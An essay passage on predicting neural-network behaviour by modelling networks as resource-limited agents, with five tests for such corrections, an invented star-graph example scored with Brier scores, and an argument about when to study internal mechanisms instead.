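*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes an older objection that one can't identify a system's computational limits without considering its possible internal mechanisms. This is often true of limits such as the number of search steps, which presupposes that the system searches, but it is less true of measured abilities. For example, Everitt and colleagues measured how accurately a model estimates the height of a block, and they didn't need a theory of how it makes the estimate.

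### Five tests for a corrected model

The dispute suggests checking whether anyone has measured the limit independently of the errors it explains. If a network fails on graphs deeper than four steps, saying that it can trace only four steps restates the result. The limit helps explain the failure if the network also loses track of its position after four steps in a different task. When independent measurement is impossible, researchers can at least set the limit using one set of cases and keep the same value for later predictions.

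A single value should also work for several tasks that use the same resource. Chapra and colleagues' fitted step accuracies fail this test because they differed so much between tasks that each summarized one task rather than describing a general property of the model. The predictor can also change the goal, for example by prompting the network to avoid a target instead of reaching it. The goal helps the model predict behavior if the old limits still predict what the network does, but not if every new goal requires new limits.

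If a corrected model describes the network's mechanism, changing the limited resource should change the behaviour in the predicted direction and by roughly the predicted amount. For example, a network's search budget should rise when it is allowed to reason for longer. Dai and Fan found that switching reasoning on did not change the median counting capacity, so the miscounting needs an explanation other than too little reasoning.

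Another useful check is to try a different architecture with the same measured limit. If two networks can both trace four steps but make different mistakes beyond that, the limit leaves out part of the mechanism, as in the case of Mary and Sally. The correction may still predict how often each network fails, but not what its wrong answers will be.

Finally, the corrected model should predict held-out cases better than both the uncorrected optimum and a plain curve of success against difficulty. Almost any sensible allowance for error will beat the optimum. The curve is much harder to beat, and it doesn't refer to a goal, so if it predicts as well as the corrected model, describing the network as a limited agent hasn't improved the predictions.

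A correction can be useful without passing every test. A fitted limit that predicts new conditions is better than an independently measured one that doesn't. The comparison on held-out cases therefore matters most, provided those cases differ from the fitted ones in a way the model should be able to handle.

### Scoring an invented example

Suppose a network has to pick the right branch of a star graph without writing anything first. A predictor has tested it on two-branch graphs two, four, six and eight steps deep, and has fitted a smooth curve to the results. In a separate test, the network could follow an unbranched chain for four steps. The search-budget model therefore predicts that it will answer correctly on graphs up to four steps deep and guess on deeper ones. The predictor now tests the network on 100 new graphs of each of four kinds.

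| Held-out graphs | Actually right | Optimal agent | Curve | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches, 3 steps | 97% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 branches, 7 steps | 52% | 100% | 54% | 50% |
| 4 branches, 3 steps | 95% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 4 branches, 7 steps | 27% | 100% | 54% | 25% |

To score a prediction, we take the square of the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average over the graphs. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If a share *s* of the answers is right and the predicted probability is *q*, the score is

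*s* · (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *s*) · *q*².

For the curve on the last row, this gives 0.27 × 0.46² + 0.73 × 0.54², or 0.270. The next table averages the scores over the two depths. Its last row shows the score of someone who knew the true success rates, which is above zero because nobody can predict the outcome of a guess.

| Prediction | Two branches | Four branches |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 0.255 | 0.390 |
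| Curve | 0.140 | 0.159 |
| Search budget | 0.140 | 0.124 |
| True success rates | 0.139 | 0.122 |

On two-branch graphs, like those used to fit the curve, the curve and the search-budget model predict equally well. On four-branch graphs, the search-budget model does much better because it correctly predicts that a network that runs out of steps will guess among four options instead of two.

However, the curve was at an unfair disadvantage because it didn't account for guessing. If we use the curve to predict skill above chance, as Xu and colleagues did, and then add the chance level for four branches, it predicts 94% at three steps and 31% at seven, and its score on four-branch graphs falls to 0.123. This removes the search budget's advantage, which came entirely from accounting for how often a guess succeeds. We can account for that without assuming that the network searches.

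To separate the search-budget model from the adjusted curve, the predictor has to change the resource, and only this comparison seriously tests the idea that the network is a limited searcher. The predictor can let the network write down the node it reaches after four steps and continue from there, which splits a seven-step problem into one of four steps and one of three. The search-budget model predicts that the network will now succeed on seven-step graphs with four branches, while the adjusted curve still predicts 31% accuracy. If the network gets 90% right, the search-budget model has a Brier score of 0.10 and the curve 0.44, where lower is better. If accuracy stays at 27%, the scores are 0.73 and 0.20.

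### How three corrections fare

The table applies the five tests to the search budgets in Jacob et al., the measured abilities in Everitt et al., and the complexity penalty in Wurgaft et al.

| Test | Search budget | Measured abilities | Complexity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit come from an independent measurement? | No, the researchers fit it to choices of the same kind | Yes, from separate tests of each ability | Partly; file compressors give the program lengths, but the researchers fit three constants |
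| Does one value serve several tasks? | Doubtful; a network's depth on star graphs varies with its training and permission to write | Partly; the same abilities enter several tasks, but the unexplained shortfall varies | No, each set of training runs has its own constants |
| Does changing the resource have the predicted effect? | Yes for human chess players, whose fitted budgets rise with the time allowed | Not tested directly | Partly; longer training leads to memorising, but later than predicted in the longest runs |
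| Does it survive a change of architecture? | The form may, but the value does not | Yes, if researchers measure the abilities again | No, the fitted penalty falls as networks get wider |
| Does it predict held-out cases better than its rivals? | By a little in chess and hardly at all in the colour game | It is usually closer than the optimal agent | It fits held-out cases closely, but most lie between fitted ones |

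The measured-ability correction is the furthest from becoming a description of mechanism, but any remaining error stays visible because the predictor can't adjust the abilities after they are measured. Everitt and colleagues could tell that models fell short of their own abilities only because separate tests had already measured those abilities. A fitted limit might have absorbed the shortfall and made the corrected model seem complete.

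A search budget comes closest to describing mechanism because it specifies a procedure as well as a limit. If the network doesn't search that way, the fitted number may still summarize its play usefully, but it doesn't count anything the network does.

The complexity penalty has the most impressive numerical fit, but it also looks the most ad hoc, because the researchers adjusted one program's length by a factor of five in only three conditions. If the factor is right because file compressors mismeasure what is simple for a transformer, then the correct lengths depend on what transformers learn easily, which is a fact about their mechanism. The factor would be more convincing if it were estimated on one task and worked unchanged on another.

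### Errors that no resource limit predicts

Corrections of this kind can't account for some errors. In self-conditioning, for example, a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, even though its capacity, training and run-time compute haven't changed. A predictor could invent a limit that tightens whenever the network sees its own mistakes, but that would only restate the finding.

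The training objective gives a better prediction, since a network trained to predict text should continue whatever pattern it sees. This is a design-stance prediction, based on what training selected for, and it requires no knowledge of circuits. The same reasoning suggests that rewarding a model for right answers should weaken the effect, which fits the results for the Qwen3 reasoning models. Those models differed in other ways too, so a better test would compare one network before and after reward training, with written reasoning switched off both times.

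Dennett's account permits this middle position, but the position may not be stable. He allowed the design stance at several levels of detail, so one can predict a computer's behaviour from its strategy-generating parts, its multipliers or its transistors. For a network, the top level is the training objective and the data. Anyone who wants more detail has to study the mechanism to find out what the individual layers learnt to do.

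A supposed design-stance prediction can also turn out to be an optimal-agent prediction with a different goal. A perfect predictor of text would expect more wrong sums after a run of wrong sums, so copying one's own mistakes is optimal for the goal of predicting text. GPT-4's bias towards 30 over 29 when counting letters is also optimal for that goal, once we allow for imperfect counting.

Even so, some predictions clearly fall in the middle. Someone who knows how Ruoss and colleagues scored forced mates can expect, without inspecting their chess network or assuming that it prefers to delay the win, that it will switch between winning plans. Facts about training, such as which outcomes it scored alike and which examples were common, can show where errors will occur or in which direction, but seldom how large the effect will be.

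Predictions based only on a network's objective can be wrong. Someone who knew only the Leela chess network's objective would have predicted that it would play the winning moves it missed. Sandmann and colleagues had to examine and alter the network's internal activity to trace this failure to a learnt preference for safe moves.

### The case for going straight to mechanism

If researchers often end up studying the network's internals anyway, they might save time by starting there. Psychologists turned to rational analysis partly because they lacked that option. As Davis explains, nobody can directly observe or intervene on a person's cognitive states, so a great many theories fit the same behaviour. Anderson, quoted by Fleig-Goldstein, complained of pulling explanations out of an "infinite grab bag of mechanisms". Assuming that people behave optimally was a way to narrow down the possible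 mechanisms.

Someone with a network's weights can read every internal value, replace any of them and run the network again on exactly the same input, so the main reason for avoiding hypotheses about mechanism no longer applies. The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved on predicting an agent from its behaviour are also less of an obstacle, because they apply when behaviour is the only evidence. Two networks that have acted identically so far may act differently under new conditions, and internal evidence might distinguish them.

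Knowing the mechanism also lets us predict behavior that no goal or limit would suggest. For example, given how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, we could expect some of its wrong answers to be off by a multiple of ten. Hypotheses about mechanism are also easier to refute. Someone can test the claim that certain neurons carry a digit by switching them off, but a predictor who claims that a network has a search budget of four can explain away a contrary result by changing the four to a five. For a small network with a narrow task and public weights, these arguments are probably decisive.

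Descriptions of mechanism are often unavailable when predictions are most useful. Anyone who has a network and can safely run it has little need of a prediction, because they can give it the task and watch. Predictions matter more when the network doesn't exist yet, when a company keeps its weights private, or when trying the task would be dangerous or expensive. In the first two cases, outsiders have no mechanism to examine. They may still know roughly what the training will reward, and they can start from limits measured on earlier models, though those limits go out of date quickly.

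Studying a network's internals could help a great deal when testing it on a task is too dangerous or expensive. But each mechanism that researchers have worked out so far covers a small piece of behaviour, such as adding two short numbers or weighing threats in chess. A task that takes a person a day draws on many such pieces, and predicting how they will combine is as hard from knowledge of the circuits as from separate measurements of each ability.

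Researchers who study mechanism also rely on the optimum to find cases worth studying, much as Fleig-Goldstein recommends. Sandmann and colleagues picked out the chess puzzles in which the network abandoned a winning move, which they could do only because the aim of the game defines what a winning move is.
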